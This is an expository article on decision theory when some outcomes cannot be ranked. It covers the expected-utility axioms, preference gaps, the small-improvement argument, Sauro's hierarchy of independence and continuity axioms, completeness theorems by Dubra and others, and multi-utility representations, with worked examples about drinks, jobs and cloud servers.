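# Decision theory with incomparable outcomes

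## Choice under risk and the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked

Decision theory studies how a person or other agent should choose among options. Much of it deals with choice under risk, where the agent knows what each option might lead to and how probable each result is, but not which result will occur. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, described to include everything she cares about. A gamble, which economists often call a lottery, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. A sure thing is also a gamble, with a single outcome that has probability 1.

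The standard theory starts from one relation, L ≽ M, which means that the chooser finds gamble L at least as good as gamble M. She prefers L to M, written L ≻ M, when L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not. She is indifferent, written L ∼ M, when both hold. It is also possible that neither holds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the mathematician and the economist who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, excluded this possibility by assumption, and most decision theorists have followed them.

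### The axioms and what they deliver

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four axioms. Below, pL + (1 − p)N denotes a mixture that gives the chooser gamble L with probability p and gamble N otherwise, where 0 < p < 1.

- Completeness, or totality: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.
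- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some p the chooser is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.

A chooser who satisfies all four behaves as if she had assigned every outcome a number u, its utility, and ranked gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Her preferences determine the numbers except for the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale.

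Suppose someone likes tea best, coffee least, and cocoa somewhere in between. To construct her utilities, we assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee. By continuity, there is some chance of tea at which a gamble between tea and coffee is exactly as good to her as getting cocoa for certain. That chance is the utility of cocoa. If it is 0.4, she must choose a fair coin flip between tea and coffee over the cocoa, because the flip has an expected utility of 0.5.

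The drinks come from Aumann (1962), *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which uses them in an example that is harder for the theory to handle. Aumann imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the gamble when the chances are reversed, and will not specify the break-even point more precisely than that. On the scale just described, her utility for cocoa lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, but her preferences don't determine an exact number. The construction requires a single probability at which her preference switches, and it relied on completeness to guarantee that one exists.

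### What the founders thought of completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the completeness axiom as provisional. They asked readers to accept "for the moment" the picture of a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete" (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*). Elsewhere they granted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can say neither which of two things they prefer nor that the two are equally desirable. They called how common this is among individuals and organizations "a question of fact" (quoted in Sauro, 2017, *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*) and said it deserved more study.

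The statistician Leonard Savage, who published a rival set of axioms in 1954, made completeness look almost like a point of logic. As Sauro explains, Savage began from the observation that nobody can prefer f to g and also g to f. That leaves a preference for f, a preference for g, or no preference, and he took the last to be indifference. Under that definition, anyone who hesitates for some other reason also counts as indifferent. Savage recognized this and considered replacing his axiom with a partial order. In a partial order, every option is at least as good as itself, and if f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h, but some pairs may stay unranked. He conceded that this would express a feeling of indecision that people are reluctant to equate with indifference. He guessed that the idea would prove unproductive, sacrificing much of the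 theory's power and adding little realism, but wrote that only an enthusiastic exploration could tell.

Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom, which requires that any two outcomes can be ranked. Savage had asked whether dropping the axiom would be useful, while Aumann doubted that there was any justification for imposing it. He thought it was perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms. People violate the others too, but on reflection they tend to feel that they shouldn't have, and he did not think this was true of completeness. Some comparisons involve situations the chooser will never face, and others are too complicated for any honest intuition, so he saw no reason why a rational person should have to make them.

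### Telling a gap from indifference

A chooser has a preference gap between two options when she prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. The options are then incomparable for her. An indifferent chooser also has no preference to report, so telling a gap from indifference requires a test.

A small bonus, or sweetening, can test whether a person is indifferent between two options, A and B. Let A+ be A with a bonus that makes her prefer it to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B as well. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, she was never indifferent between A and B. Savage had already suggested the bonus as a sign of indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the full argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and the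 philosopher Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Philosophers tend to remember Joseph Raz's 1986 example, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. A slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two careers were not equally good to begin with.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this the small-improvement argument. Her version of the career case compares law with philosophy and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. She acknowledged that careers are hard to judge, so one might be better without the chooser being able to tell. She therefore turned to a case that leaves less room for ignorance. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first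 jasmine, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what the taster could be missing, because the question is only how the drinks taste to her.

Chang also gave an argument that does not rely on any particular pair. Suppose two careers are very different and the salary of the first can vary. With a high enough salary it is the better career, and with a low enough salary it is the worse. Suppose also that, for careers this different, adding a single dollar can never turn the worse one into the better one. Then at some salary the first career is neither better nor worse than the second. The two cannot be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents less would make the first career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a difference of one dollar would turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the assumption.

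This second argument is weaker. As Chang acknowledged, it resembles the puzzle of how many hairs make a man not bald, and some philosophers hold that such cases show only that the word "better" is vague or that we don't know which option is better. The coffee and tea example matters more for a theory of preferences than for a theory of value, because the chooser is a good authority on what she prefers.

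Chang argued that the drinks are comparable because they stand in a fourth positive relation, which she called being "on a par". She kept "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation at all. The distinction matters in the philosophy of value but makes less difference to the structure of preference, since in either case the chooser prefers neither option and a small bonus does not change that.

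### Where gaps come from

A person may be unable to rank two outcomes because he lacks information about them. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) gives the example of Bob, who wants piano lessons and has offers from two teachers. Carl offers a class of five at $15 a person or private lessons at $35. Mary offers a class of three at $20 or private lessons at $40. Bob prefers Carl's private lessons to Carl's class because he thinks five pupils are too many. He prefers Mary's class to her private lessons, which seem overpriced by comparison. Asked to choose between Mary's class and Carl's private lessons, he says he doesn't know and will have to attend the trial lessons first.

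Bonatti and colleagues infer from this reply that Bob is not indifferent, since an indifferent man would flip a coin. This does not follow, because someone exactly indifferent between two uncertain prospects may still want to learn more before choosing, in case one teacher turns out to be much better. The standard theory accommodates this by treating "attend both trial lessons, then decide" as a further option with its own expected utility. Sweetening one option would be a better test. If Mary lowered her price by a dollar and Bob still could not say which teacher he preferred, his preferences would have a gap.

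The same caution applies to Sauro's example of a diner who must choose between two dishes, pipi cruschi and stigghiola, without knowing anything about either. Asked whether he likes them equally, he would naturally answer, "How can I know?" In classical theory, he would assign probabilities to the ways each dish might taste and work out which is the better bet. His ignorance leaves the dishes unranked only if he can't do this, either because he has no definite probabilities, which is a separate problem, or because he doesn't know how much he would care about the results.

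Outcomes can also be incomparable to a chooser who has full information, because they differ in several respects and she has no settled rate at which she would trade one respect for another. In *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, Raskoff starts with a choice between oatmeal and pancakes for breakfast, where the standard model assumes that the diner has a fixed rate of exchange between health and taste. She then turns to decisions where that assumption looks far less safe, such as whether to continue an invasive chemotherapy that is unlikely to work or to die comfortably in hospice care. A patient might know all the medical facts and still have no such rate, and a slightly better hospice room would probably not settle the choice.

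Gaps of this kind can even follow from an explicit rule. Cailloux and Destercke give a simplified version of ELECTRE III, a method for comparing alternatives on several criteria. One alternative counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two criteria out of three, unless a veto applies because it falls short by 2 points or more on some criterion. Compare (0, 0, 2) with (1, 1, 0). The second does better on two criteria but falls short by 2 points on the third, so the veto applies. The first does better on only one. Neither is at least as good as the other, and more facts would not help, because the rule is already complete.

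Groups are a third source. Each member of a family or board may have a full ranking, yet the members may never agree on a common one. A cautious way to represent such a group's preferences is to keep only the comparisons all members agree on and leave the rest open.

Finally, a ranking may be too large to state. In another example from Bonatti and colleagues, Alice wants a software agent to search eBay for a phone, and the agent asks her for a full ranking of the offers. She can rank three operating systems, three brands and four colours separately, and she prefers lower prices. But she cannot say that one attribute comes first. She prefers a phone with the best system and the worst brand to one with the second-best of each, but she also prefers the best brand with the second-best system to the second-best brand with the best system. Even without prices there are 36 combinations, which makes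 630 pairs to compare. Alice may well have a preference for every pair, in which case only the instructions she gives the agent are incomplete.

Cailloux and Destercke show what an analyst can infer from such partial instructions. Suppose the analyst knows only that a client prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that changing a score two alternatives share never changes their order. The analyst can then infer that the client prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but not how the client would rank (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2), even if the client has a firm opinion.

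### An example in numbers

Incomparability is easiest to express in numbers when it comes from unsettled rates of exchange. Suppose a woman with a job receives some other offers. Each offer is a pair (x, y), where x is the change in pay from her present job and y is the change in free time, both in suitable units, so her present job is (0, 0). She is sure that a unit of pay is worth at least a third of a unit of free time to her and at most three units, but she has no settled rate within that range.

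The utility functions u1 = 3x + y and u2 = x + 3y represent the two ends of the range, with pay weighted most in u1 and least in u2. Every rate in between corresponds to a weighted average of the two, up to a change of unit. So if one job scores at least as high as another on both functions, it does so at every rate she considers possible, and she can rank it at least as high. If the functions put the two jobs in opposite orders, she can't rank them.

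| Job | Change in pay and free time | u1 = 3x + y | u2 = x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present job | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (4, −2) | 10 | −2 |
| B | (−2, 4) | −2 | 10 |
| A+ | (4.25, −1.75) | 11 | −1 |
| B+ | (−1.75, 4.25) | −1 | 11 |

Offer A brings more pay and less free time, and offer B the reverse. Of any two among A, B and her present job, each scores higher on one function. Offers A+ and B+ add a quarter of a unit to both scores. She prefers A+ to A because it scores higher on both functions, but she still cannot rank A+ against her present job or B. By the bonus test, she was therefore not indifferent between A and either of them.

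A gap also has a width, which is the improvement one option needs to overtake the other. Adding an amount t to both of A's coordinates raises both its scores by 4t, so A overtakes the present job once t reaches 1/2 but needs t = 3 to overtake B. Gaps, unlike indifference, are not transitive. She has a gap between A and B and another between B and A+, but she has a clear preference between A and A+.

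### Maximal options and the choice to wait

With complete preferences, a finite list of options always contains at least one best option, meaning one that is at least as good as every other. If the preferences have gaps, the list may have none. Among the present job, A and B, no job is at least as good as the other two. All three are maximal, however, meaning that she prefers nothing else on the list to any of them. If A+ is added to the list, A is no longer maximal, but the present job and B still are.

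Transitivity is enough to ensure that every finite list has at least one maximal option. Someone who starts at any option and moves to a preferred one whenever possible can never return to an option they have left. Because the list is finite, they must eventually stop, and the option where they stop is maximal.

Whether a maximal option is good enough to choose is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two standards, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen. Under "optimization", only a best option is justified, so the woman would have no justified choice. Under "maximization", she may choose any option that is not worse than another. Maximization is more usable, but it is permissive. It allows her to keep her present job, although no single rate of exchange between pay and free time would make it the best option. The present job beats A only if a unit of pay is worth less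 than half a unit of free time, and it beats B only if a unit of pay is worth more than two units of free time.

Sauro observes that in the classical picture, a chooser facing a and b can take a, take b, or flip a coin. An agent acting for somebody else can also put off the decision and ask the client. An indifferent client has already said that either option will do, so the agent has no reason to ask, but a client whose preferences don't rank a and b has given no such permission.

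Suppose an agent knows the woman's range of rates and is given all the jobs in the table except B+. It can strike out A, which is worse than A+, and should return the other three to her. If she then decides that a unit of pay is worth exactly one unit of free time, A+ comes to 2.5, B to 2 and her present job to 0, so she should choose A+. If the agent had instead picked one of the three at random, it might have kept her in her present job.

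If Sauro's diner is starving and cannot wait, he will let a coin decide between the two dishes, just as he might if he were indifferent. One forced choice therefore cannot show whether he is indifferent or unable to rank the dishes. Savage wanted to determine what a person prefers from decisions, not introspection, so for him this was close to a reason for ignoring the difference. But further choices can reveal it. Suppose the diner is offered a small discount on one dish, then the same discount on the other. If he is indifferent, he will choose the discounted dish each time, but if he cannot rank the dishes, he may keep flipping his coin.

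## Which axioms survive when some outcomes cannot be ranked

The obvious way to allow preference gaps is to replace the completeness axiom with reflexivity, which requires every gamble to be at least as good as itself. This is enough for sure outcomes, but Sauro showed that for gambles it leaves open which theory remains, because theorists have stated independence and continuity in several ways. A complete preference that satisfies one standard set of axioms satisfies them all, but a preference with gaps may satisfy some and violate others.

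### The axioms in their different forms

Sauro compares two forms of independence. As before, p is any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

- Two-way independence is the axiom given earlier, under which mixing L and M with the same N never changes how they compare.
- One-way independence, which he takes from the economist Roger Myerson, is a rule of substitution. If L ≽ M and L′ ≽ M′, then pL + (1 − p)L′ ≽ pM + (1 − p)M′, and the first mixture is strictly better if L ≻ M.

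Under the one-way form, a preference between the parts carries over to the mixtures. The two-way form also lets us infer a preference between the parts from a preference between the mixtures.

He also compares three forms of continuity.

- The endpoint axiom: if N is worse than every mixture of L and M, then N is not better than L or M itself. The same holds with "worse" and "better" exchanged.
- Solvability: the continuity axiom given earlier, under which some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M whenever L ≻ M ≻ N.
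- Closedness: if one sequence of gambles approaches L, another approaches M, and each gamble in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then L ≽ M.

Solvability axioms are common in mathematical psychology. *A Consolidation of the Theory of Individual Choice* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) connects them with the continuity axioms of economics for complete and transitive preferences.

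Pairing each of the two forms of independence with each of the three forms of continuity gives six systems. With transitivity and completeness added, all six describe exactly the people who maximize expected utility. Even without completeness, transitivity ensures that two-way independence implies one-way independence, and that solvability and closedness each imply the endpoint axiom. The proofs of the converses use completeness in three places.

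Deriving two-way independence from one-way independence requires completeness. Suppose pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N. If the chooser preferred M to L, one-way independence would make the mixture with M strictly better, so she does not prefer M to L. Completeness then implies that L is at least as good as M. Without completeness, L and M might be incomparable.

With completeness, the endpoint axiom implies solvability. Suppose L ≻ M ≻ N, and let the probability of L in a mixture of L and N rise from 0 to 1. The mixture is worse than M at first and better at the end. At the point where this changes, it is neither better nor worse than M, so by completeness the agent is indifferent between the two. Without completeness, Aumann's cocoa drinker is a counterexample, because she need not be indifferent at any probability in the range where she prefers neither the mixture nor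 M.

Sauro derives closedness from the expected utility theorem, which represents preferences with numbers. If each number in one sequence is at least as large as its counterpart in another, the same is true of their limits. This derivation doesn't apply to someone who cannot rank some outcomes, because no single utility function represents their preferences.

### The hierarchy without completeness

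When reflexivity replaces completeness, the six systems are no longer all equivalent. Sauro proved that the table below lists every relation between the systems, and added another system that combines solvability with closedness.

| Form of independence | Form of continuity | Strictly stronger than |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | Endpoint axiom | No other system here |
| Two-way | Endpoint axiom | One-way independence with the endpoint axiom |
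| One-way | Solvability | One-way independence with the endpoint axiom |
| Two-way | Solvability | All three systems above |
| One-way or two-way (equivalent) | Closedness | Both systems with the endpoint axiom |
| Two-way | Solvability and closedness | All the others |

A ranking of gambles over just two outcomes can satisfy one-way independence without satisfying two-way independence. In a version of Sauro's example that uses drinks, someone prefers whichever gamble gives her the higher chance of tea instead of coffee, except that she can't compare coffee for certain with anything except itself.

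Her preferences satisfy one-way independence. If certain coffee is on one side of a comparison she accepts, it is also on the other, so it adds no tea to either side. In every other comparison, the better side has at least as high a chance of tea as the worse side. So when two comparisons are mixed in the same proportion, the mixture of the better sides has at least as high a chance of tea as the mixture of the worse sides, and a strictly higher chance if she had a strict preference in either comparison. Solvability also holds. Whenever L ≻ M ≻ N, none of the three is certain coffee, so all three are ranked by their chance of tea, and some mixture of L and N gives exactly the same chance as M.

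Two-way independence fails, however. Mixing certain coffee half and half with a fair coin flip between tea and coffee gives a 25% chance of tea, and mixing certain tea with the flip in the same way gives a 75% chance. She prefers the 75% chance, so two-way independence would require her to prefer certain tea to certain coffee, but she has no preference between them. Closedness fails too. Chances of tea of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on are all worse than the coin flip, but these gambles approach certain coffee, which she can't compare with the coin flip.

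It is no accident that both axioms fail together, because one-way independence and closedness jointly imply two-way independence. Suppose ½L + ½N ≽ ½M + ½N. By one-way independence, the chooser can mix both sides with L, giving L a weight of one third, and the comparison still holds. She can do the same with M. The two results form a chain:

⅔L + ⅓N ≽ ⅓L + ⅓M + ⅓N ≽ ⅔M + ⅓N.

The odds of L to N began at one to one and are now two to one. Further rounds raise them to four to one, then eight to one, and N's probability approaches zero. By closedness, L ≽ M.

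Few people feel about coffee as this person does, but the example isolates what the two-way form adds. One-way independence preserves preferences under mixing, and two-way independence also preserves gaps. Sauro proved that if A and B are incomparable and two-way independence holds, then any two different gambles between A and B are also incomparable. The woman choosing between jobs would then be unable to rank a gamble with a 50% chance of A and otherwise B against one with a 51% chance of A. That seems right for her, because moving one percentage point from B to A is a small version of the trade between pay and free time that she already could not evaluate.

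Even in the strongest system, some mixtures of incomparable outcomes can be ranked. Someone who can't rank A against B+ or B against A+ should still prefer a coin flip between A+ and B+ to one between A and B, since A+ improves on A and B+ on B. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives up two-way independence because, combined with other plausible axioms, it can lead someone to prefer a gamble to what she has even though she prefers none of the gamble's outcomes to what she has.

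### How solvability closes gaps

Solvability is a very strong assumption when preferences are incomplete, although continuity axioms like it are mostly technicalities when preferences are complete. Suppose a chooser is unsure how to rank X and Y but can name an option T that is better than both and an option W that is worse than both. Solvability implies that X and Y are each exactly as good as some mixture of T and W. Any two such mixtures are comparable, because the one with more T is at least as good, so X and Y are comparable too.

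Most of the gaps described so far have this diamond shape. A job with far more pay and free time would be better than both A and B, and a job with far less of each would be worse than both. Solvability would therefore rule out the woman's gap between A and B. This argument works even with only one-way independence.

For Sauro, this creates two practical problems for software agents. If a user tells an agent that two outcomes in such a diamond are incomparable, no preference satisfies both that statement and the agent's axioms. If the user says nothing about the pair, the agent assumes she has a ranking it hasn't learned yet. Sauro proved that neither problem arises for the two systems with the endpoint axiom, which can accommodate any consistent set of statements about outcomes.

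Without solvability, a chooser may be unable to compare some gambles even when she can rank everything that goes into them. The cocoa drinker ranks tea, cocoa and coffee, but cannot compare cocoa with some gambles on tea and coffee. In Sauro's example, a chooser completely ranks four gambles, which from worst to best are M₁, L₁, L₂ and M₂, but she cannot compare an even mixture of L₁ and L₂ with an even mixture of M₁ and M₂. The example satisfies two-way independence and closedness.

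### When two mild axioms force a complete ranking

Preferences can satisfy either closedness or the Archimedean axiom and still leave some outcomes unranked. The Archimedean axiom excludes outcomes so bad that even a minute chance of them would overturn a preference. Imposing both axioms together conflicts with leaving outcomes unranked.

The general theorem covers options of any kind, not only gambles. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, considered a reflexive and transitive ranking with at least one strict preference, on a connected space, meaning one that cannot be divided into two separate open parts. Suppose that for every option x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set, as do those that x is at least as good as, while the options strictly better than x form an open set, as do those strictly worse. Then the ranking is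 complete. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, point out that the ranking itself can supply the topology if its strict sets are declared open and its weak sets closed. If a ranking has both a strict preference and a pair of options it does not rank, the resulting space is always disconnected.

Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, brought the result to gambles. His version uses two continuity axioms.

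- Mixture continuity: for any L, M and N, the set of probabilities p at which pL + (1 − p)M ≽ N is closed, so it includes its own limits.
- The strong Archimedean axiom: if L ≻ M, then for any N at all, some small enough chance of getting N instead of L leaves the gamble better than M.

Dubra proved that any two of mixture continuity, the strong Archimedean axiom and completeness imply the third. This holds for every reflexive and transitive ranking of the gambles over a finite set of outcomes that satisfies two-way independence and has at least one strict preference.

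Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, reached the same conclusion from two assumptions weaker than independence. One is betweenness, under which a mixture of two gambles ranks between them. The other, cone-monotonicity, holds when outcomes are real numbers and the chooser respects stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, its chance of doing at least that well is at least as high, and for some outcome it is higher.

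With two-way independence, a short argument shows why the gaps disappear. Let L ≻ M, and let N be incomparable with M. Start from L and gradually replace it with N. By the Archimedean axiom, whenever the mixture is better than M, it stays better for at least one more small step. Let K be the mixture where this initial stretch of better mixtures ends. By mixture continuity, K is still at least as good as M, so it can't be N, which is not. K can't be strictly better than M either, or the stretch would continue. So the chooser is indifferent between K and M.

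Since L ≻ M and M is exactly as good as K, L ≻ K. But K is L with some of it replaced by N, so two-way independence gives L ≻ N. Then K, which still contains some L, is better than N. Since M is exactly as good as K, M is also better than N, so M and N are comparable after all. The mirror image of the argument shows that nothing is incomparable with L. Every other gamble must be strictly better or strictly worse than at least one of L and M, so the same reasoning applies to it, and the whole ranking is complete.

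### What it costs to keep the gaps

The woman choosing between jobs shows where a person with gaps escapes this argument. Suppose she ranks gambles by their expected scores on both u1 and u2, a rule that depends on representing preferences by a set of utility functions. Job C offers half a unit more pay and half a unit more free time than her present job. It scores 2 on both functions, so she prefers it. Now let a chance of job B replace part of C:

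| Chance of B (otherwise C) | Expected u1 | Expected u2 | Compared with her present job (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Better |
| 1/4 | 1 | 4 | Better |
| 1/2 | 0 | 6 | Depends on how she treats ties |
| 3/4 | −1 | 8 | Incomparable |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | Incomparable |

She is never indifferent between the gamble and her present job. When the chance of B is exactly one half, the gamble is as good as her job at one end of her range of exchange rates and better at all the others. If she treats that as a preference for the gamble, she violates the Archimedean axiom, because any further chance of B, even one in a billion, leaves the two unranked. If she instead leaves them unranked at one half, she violates mixture continuity, because gambles with slightly less of B are all better than her job, but the gamble they approach is not at least as good as her job.

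Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) name the two defects in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*. Preferences are "fragile" if an arbitrarily small change to the options can turn a strict preference into incomparability, and "flimsy" if such a change can make incomparable options comparable. In their simplest example of fragility, someone prefers a for certain to b for certain but cannot compare any other two gambles on a and b, so she loses her preference for a if it carries any risk of b. Her preferences are bizarre, but they also violate independence. In the job case, fragility affects only gambles that tie at an extreme rate of exchange, and it is much easier to accept.

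In *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) extended Dubra's theorem to infinitely many outcomes and examined the standard, weaker Archimedean axiom, which applies only when N is worse than M. Together with mixture continuity and two-way independence, this axiom allows some pairs to be incomparable but makes comparability transitive, so if X is comparable with Y and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z.

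The options then fall into separate groups, with a full ranking within each group and no comparisons between groups. McCarthy and Mikkola give the example of someone who ranks pairs of numbers by the first number, but only when the second numbers are equal. They observe that this does not fit the people who motivated the theory. Someone who can't compare two options can usually think of a third that is better than both, which would be impossible if the two were in separate groups. The woman in the jobs example can easily think of such an option, so she has to give up mixture continuity or even the weaker Archimedean axiom.

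They call their theorem an impossibility result. Both kinds of continuity exclude infinitely small differences in value. Few people object to that, but excluding them thoroughly implies completeness, which many people reject. The responses they list include choosing one kind of continuity to suit the application, changing the usual link between strict and weak preference, and accepting the theorem as a new argument for completeness. They also suggest that the theorem might count against independence. But rejecting independence does not seem to avoid the result, because Galaabaatar and colleagues derived completeness without any independence axiom. They used mixture continuity, an Archimedean axiom and a weakened form of transitivity, and assumed at least one strict preference.

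The theorem is not a very persuasive argument for completeness. Galaabaatar and colleagues note that no observation could refute either continuity axiom, even in principle, since each concerns what happens at a limit or for some unspecified small probability. Aumann thought the two axioms equally plausible. Someone who definitely cannot rank two careers has little reason to adopt a ranking just to satisfy both axioms, since violating one affects only how she treats borderline gambles.

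### What every system keeps

Much ordinary reasoning about risk doesn't require completeness and is valid in all of these systems. Sauro derived three principles from his weakest set of axioms, one-way independence and the endpoint axiom, so the principles also hold in all the others.

He illustrates them with a molecular biology laboratory that wants to rent a cloud server. Servers differ in memory, storage and price per hour. Some providers vary the price with demand and publish past prices, so the laboratory knows what hardware it would get but has only probabilities for the price. Other things being equal, it prefers lower prices, more memory and more storage. At any given price, it cares more about memory than storage. It has not said whether more memory is worth a higher price.

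By monotonicity in probability, if L ≻ M, then of two gambles that each yield either L or M, the one with the higher chance of L is better. For example, if a server with 16 GB of memory and 250 GB of storage will cost either $0.20 or $0.60, a 1/2 chance of paying $0.20 is better than a 1/3 chance.

By dominance, if every outcome of one gamble is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first gamble is at least as good. Suppose a laboratory is offered a server with 8 GB of memory and 500 GB of storage, priced at $0.40 or $0.60 with equal chances. It is also offered a server with 16 GB of memory and 250 GB of storage, priced at $0.20 with probability 1/4 and $0.40 with probability 3/4. The 16 GB server has more memory, and its highest possible price is the 8 GB server's lowest, so the laboratory should prefer it whatever the probabilities are.

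The third principle covers many cases that dominance can't decide. Moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, with no other change, makes a gamble better. By transitivity, a series of such shifts also makes it better. The chooser needs to rank only the pairs of outcomes involved in the shifts.

Now suppose the 8 GB server costs $0.20, $0.40 or $0.60 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the 16 GB server costs $0.20 or $0.40 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Dominance is no help. The laboratory can't compare the 8 GB server at $0.20 with the 16 GB server at $0.40, since one is cheaper and the other has more memory. But it can still get from the 8 GB offer to the 16 GB offer by improving shifts:

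| Probability moved from | To 16 GB at $0.20 | To 16 GB at $0.40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB at $0.20 | 1/4 | Not allowed | 1/4 |
| 8 GB at $0.40 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| 8 GB at $0.60 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Each permitted shift leads to a server with more memory at the same or a lower price. The totals match the probabilities in the two offers, so the 16 GB offer is better.

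Finding such a table by hand is feasible with five outcomes but not with hundreds, so Sauro turned the search into a standard problem about flows through a network. His method first subtracts the target gamble's probabilities from the starting gamble's, which cancels whatever they share. Outcomes with a surplus of probability become suppliers, and those with a shortfall become receivers. A pipe runs from a supplier to a receiver wherever the chooser strictly prefers the receiving outcome. The pipes have unlimited capacity, but each supplier can send only its surplus and each receiver can take only its shortfall. Improving shifts lead from the starting gamble to the target exactly when the largest possible flow uses up the whole surplus. The work grows at most with the cube of the number of outcomes, so a software agent can run the test on long lists of offers.

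When a chooser ranks all the outcomes without ties, the test gives the same answer as first-order stochastic dominance. When she cannot rank some outcomes, the test still works from the rankings she has. Sauro also proved that in the two systems with the endpoint axiom, the test detects every ranking of gambles that follows from the axioms and the chooser's statements about outcomes. If no outcomes are tied, one gamble passes against another exactly when every preference that satisfies the axioms and fits those statements ranks the first gamble higher.

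A small change to the server offers makes the test fail. If the chance that the 8 GB server costs $0.20 rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and the chance that it costs $0.40 falls to 7/20, then 2/5 of the probability must move from the 8 GB server at $0.20. It can go only to the 16 GB server at $0.20, which can receive at most 1/3. The laboratory's statements then no longer determine which offer it should take. It should take the 8 GB offer, which now has the better chance of the $0.20 price, if getting that price matters far more to it than memory, and the 16 GB offer if memory matters far more.

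## The view that a gamble is better when every admissible utility function says so

Most economists who give up completeness keep independence and some form of continuity, and replace the single utility function with a set of functions. The functions in this set are called admissible, and each values the outcomes in a way the chooser has not ruled out. Under the unanimity rule, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every admissible function. The woman choosing between jobs follows this rule when she ranks gambles by their expected scores on both u1 and u2.

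Von Neumann and Morgenstern had something like this view in mind. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021), they imagined a utility with several components but did not develop the theory. Aumann gave the first systematic treatment, using only one utility function.

### Aumann's single function

Aumann asked less of a utility function than the standard theory does. He assumed transitivity, independence and the endpoint axiom, having judged mixture continuity too strong for his purposes. For gambles over a finite list of outcomes, he showed that there is a function u with two properties:

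- If L ≻ M, the expected value of u is higher for L than for M.
- If L ∼ M, the expected value of u is the same for both.

In the standard theory both statements also hold in reverse, so the preferences can be read off the numbers. Aumann's function agrees with every preference the chooser has, but it also assigns numbers to pairs she can't rank. In the job example, one such function, u1 + u2, gives her present job 0, A and B 8 each, and A+ 10. It ranks A+ above A, as she does, but it also ranks A above her present job, though she doesn't prefer A to it, and it ties A with B as if she were indifferent. The function 2u1 + u2 agrees with her preferences just as well, but gives A 18 and B 6. Neither set of numbers shows which differences correspond to preferences.

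Such a function is still useful. If an option has the highest expected value on the menu, the chooser prefers nothing else there to it, because anything she preferred would have a higher value. An agent acting for the woman could therefore maximize u1 + u2 and be sure of choosing a maximal option. Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that this does not help someone who needs to know all the options she might choose, or the pairs between which she is undecided.

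In 1964 Aumann reported that one of the theorems in his paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the ranking, or if a stronger Archimedean axiom replaces the original one. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, add that his argument for a single function does not extend to an infinite list of outcomes.

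### From one function to a set

Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published the central theorem of this approach in 2004. It applies when the outcomes form a compact metric space, which covers any finite list and also, for example, all sums of money from $0 to $1,000. They assumed that the ranking of gambles is reflexive and transitive and that it satisfies two-way independence and closedness. These conditions hold exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

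L ≽ M if and only if E(L, u) ≥ E(M, u) for every u in U,

where E(L, u) is the expected value of u under gamble L.

The idea of the proof is geometric and is easiest to follow with finitely many outcomes. A gamble is then a list of probabilities, and L − M is a list of changes in probability that add up to zero. This list gives the direction from M to L.

Given independence, whether L ≽ M depends only on the direction of L − M. Suppose that L − M = L′ − M′. Then an even mixture of L and M′ is the same gamble as an even mixture of M and L′. By independence, L ≽ M exactly when this gamble is at least as good as an even mixture of M and M′, and the same is true of L′ ≽ M′. So L ≽ M exactly when L′ ≽ M′. If L − M is instead a positive multiple of L′ − M′, the same argument works with uneven mixtures.

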